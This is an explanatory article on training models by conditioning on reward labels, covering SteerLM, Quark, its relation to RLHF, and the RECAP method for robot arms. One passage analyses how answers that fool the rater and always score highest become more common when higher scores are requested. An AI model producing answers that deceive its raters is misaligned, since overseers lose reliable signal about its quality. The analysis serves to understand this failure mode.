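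*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method doesn't explicitly make the answers follow the requested attributes. The Decision Transformer has the same weakness, as described earlier. The paper's fix, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the trained model and uses the rating network to estimate how probable each answer should be, given the requested attributes. It applies Bayes' rule as in the formula above. Further training reduces the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and these estimates. The loss now depends on the attributes of the model's own answers, but only as estimated by the rating network.

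A label can also be a number. The forum post *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* describes software that turns a numerical reward into a vector the same length as a token embedding and feeds it to the language model. The post raises the possibility of asking for a reward of 2 when the highest in training was 1, but doesn't test it. The model would have to generalise, as it would for any target higher than those in its training data.

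Many current training pipelines still use scores but don't give them to the model as labels. Russo notes that developers now routinely generate many answers, keep the high-scoring ones and fine-tune on those, and names DeepSeek-R1 as a large system that does so. Because the scores only filter the training data, the user can't choose a target score. Labels still appear in recent research. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), the language model Mancelle-3B learns from signals that a program extracts from each reply. At run time, the program computes the signal from examples or a description of the desired concept. One baseline, a SteerLM-style model, learned from about 361,000 conversations, each preceded by a written list of attributes and their levels.

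### Conditioning compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce text with higher predicted ratings. Some AI safety researchers prefer to condition the language model on a rating. They argue that a conditioned model learns to reproduce the whole range of text that earned that rating, whereas RLHF pushes the model towards whatever text has the highest predicted rating.

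Mathematically, the difference is one of degree. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. With a penalty of strength λ and a reward r, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

If r is the log probability that a rater approves of the answer and λ is 1, this is exactly the conditioned policy. Lowering λ has the same effect as raising the exponent w in the method of Frans and colleagues. As λ approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward remain.

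Russo also shows that, on fresh samples, the first step of training on successful answers points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. If a developer draws new samples after every step, the two algorithms differ only in step size. If the developer instead takes many steps on one batch, the model approaches the conditioned policy for that batch and stops there. Quark falls between these two cases.

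Quark's output had no more distinct word pairs than PPO's, even though conditioning is supposed to preserve variety, which helps users who want several different suggestions. Both methods included a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty may affect variety more than the choice of method does. Quark did stay closer than PPO to the original model's perplexity, but conditioning doesn't guarantee this. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM moved far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the failure may not be typical.

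The other argument is that when ratings contain errors, a user of a conditioned model can ask for a score that is good but not exceptional, and so get fewer answers that only look excellent. Suppose 1% of a model's answers fool the rater and always score 10. Of the honest answers, 20% score at least 8, including 1% that score 10. If the user asks for at least 8, about 5% of the answers will be deceptive. If the user asks for 10, about half will be. RLHF without a penalty would also produce only answers that score 10, and possibly only deceptive ones if those are easier to learn.

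So conditioning reduces this problem only if the requested score is moderate. It doesn't correct the rater's mistakes, and asking for a higher score makes them more common in the output. Retraining helped with the careless grader, but it doesn't help here because the deceptive answers score 10 every time, so a second round with the same request leaves their share unchanged. Quark's top label is worse because the program sorts the pool again each round, so a label that at first means "at least 8" can gradually come to mean "10".

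In the toxicity experiments, Perspective's scores did not fully match human judgments. Perspective rated Quark's text as less toxic than PPO's. On the original benchmark, human judges found Quark's text less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%, but on prompts from a different source they favoured Quark by 15% to 8%.

Supporters of conditioning also concede that it makes the model's task harder, because the model has to learn what text looks like at every rating. The evidence on performance is mixed. Quark slightly beat PPO on automatic measures, while RLHF slightly beat ordinary conditional fine-tuning in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Unlike conditional fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, Quark kept generating new training text. The case for conditioning is also weaker for an agent that acts in the world, because a variety of behaviours is less useful than a variety of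 drafts.

### Labelling a robot's actions instead of its episodes

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence apply conditioning to physical robots with a method called RECAP. Their model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. The label is "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether an action was better than usual for its situation, and doesn't describe the return of the whole episode.

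The method needs a person to record only whether each episode succeeded. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed episode. A value network learns from the recorded outcomes to predict the return from each situation, which for a successful episode is minus the number of steps still needed. The advantage of an action is then

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

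where o_t is what the robot observes at step t, V is the value network's prediction and N is 50 during fine-tuning. Say the network expects the robot to need 400 more steps. If it expects 320 after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, meaning that the robot has saved 30 steps. If the robot fumbles and the network then expects 420, the advantage is −70. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold.

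The developers choose the threshold so that a fixed share of actions is positive, usually about 40% during fine-tuning, which keeps the requested label common. In the earlier 20-step task, the behaviour policy picks the right action half the time. If each right action earns a point, almost no trajectory earns 20. But with an accurate value network and a one-step advantage, every right action has a positive label and every wrong one a negative label, so a perfect learner asked for positive actions would earn 20 after a single round.

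The labels also separate good actions from mistakes within both failed and successful episodes, so the policy can learn good actions from either. Luck affects the labels less because the value network predicts an average outcome instead of crediting an action with everything that happened afterwards, though luck within the 50 steps still counts. In the first phase of training, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, Amin and colleagues use the outcome of the whole episode instead of the 50-step window. The resulting labels are noisier but require less computation.

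But the user can no longer ask for a particular level of performance. The developer sets the standard when choosing the threshold for a positive label. Training on demonstrations gave Amin and colleagues a reliable but slow policy for folding T-shirts and shorts, so they labelled only about 10% of actions as positive to encourage speed. The label also depends on how the people and earlier policies that produced the data behaved, so an action that would help only if followed by better actions than theirs may still get a negative label.

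### Results on real robots

Amin and colleagues tested the robots on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then let it practise and retrained it on the results. Human operators sometimes stepped in to correct mistakes, and these corrections always got a positive label. On espresso and a varied laundry task, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

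Those gains combine the effect of the labels with that of the new data and corrections. A better test of the labels is a comparison on the simpler laundry task, where RECAP, a version of PPO, and advantage-weighted regression were trained on the same robot data. Advantage-weighted regression gives better actions more weight in training, so it resembles a soft filter. It succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and both it and PPO completed far fewer items per hour than RECAP. The comparison may understate how well PPO can perform, because PPO normally collects new data after every few updates and here was trained on a fixed dataset.

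The method was also good at removing a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it incorrectly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. As described earlier, success conditioning should also be good at removing mistakes in theory.

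On the box task, boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. Each round starts from the original pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing gradual drift. Their method relies on people to judge success, reset the scene and correct errors, and the robot explores little beyond what it already does.

Other groups have since adopted RECAP or compared their own methods with it. *SOP* (2026) reports results for restocking shelves, with a separate threshold for each task. A model trained on several tasks succeeded 75% of the time at restocking a freezer, the same as a model trained on that task alone. For an open cooler, the model trained on several tasks succeeded 80% of the time and the single-task model 86%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses an adapted version of RECAP as a baseline for learning across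 96 robots. This version has a separate value network for each task and labels 30% of actions positive.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) compares RECAP with a method that deliberately puts the robot in difficult situations and records how people recover from them. RECAP's original code was not available, so the test used an independent reproduction that learned only from a fixed dataset, without RECAP's rounds of practice. RECAP's data came from the robot's ordinary attempts and contained fewer serious failures than the other method's data. *RePO-VLA* concludes that neither method has been shown to be better overall.
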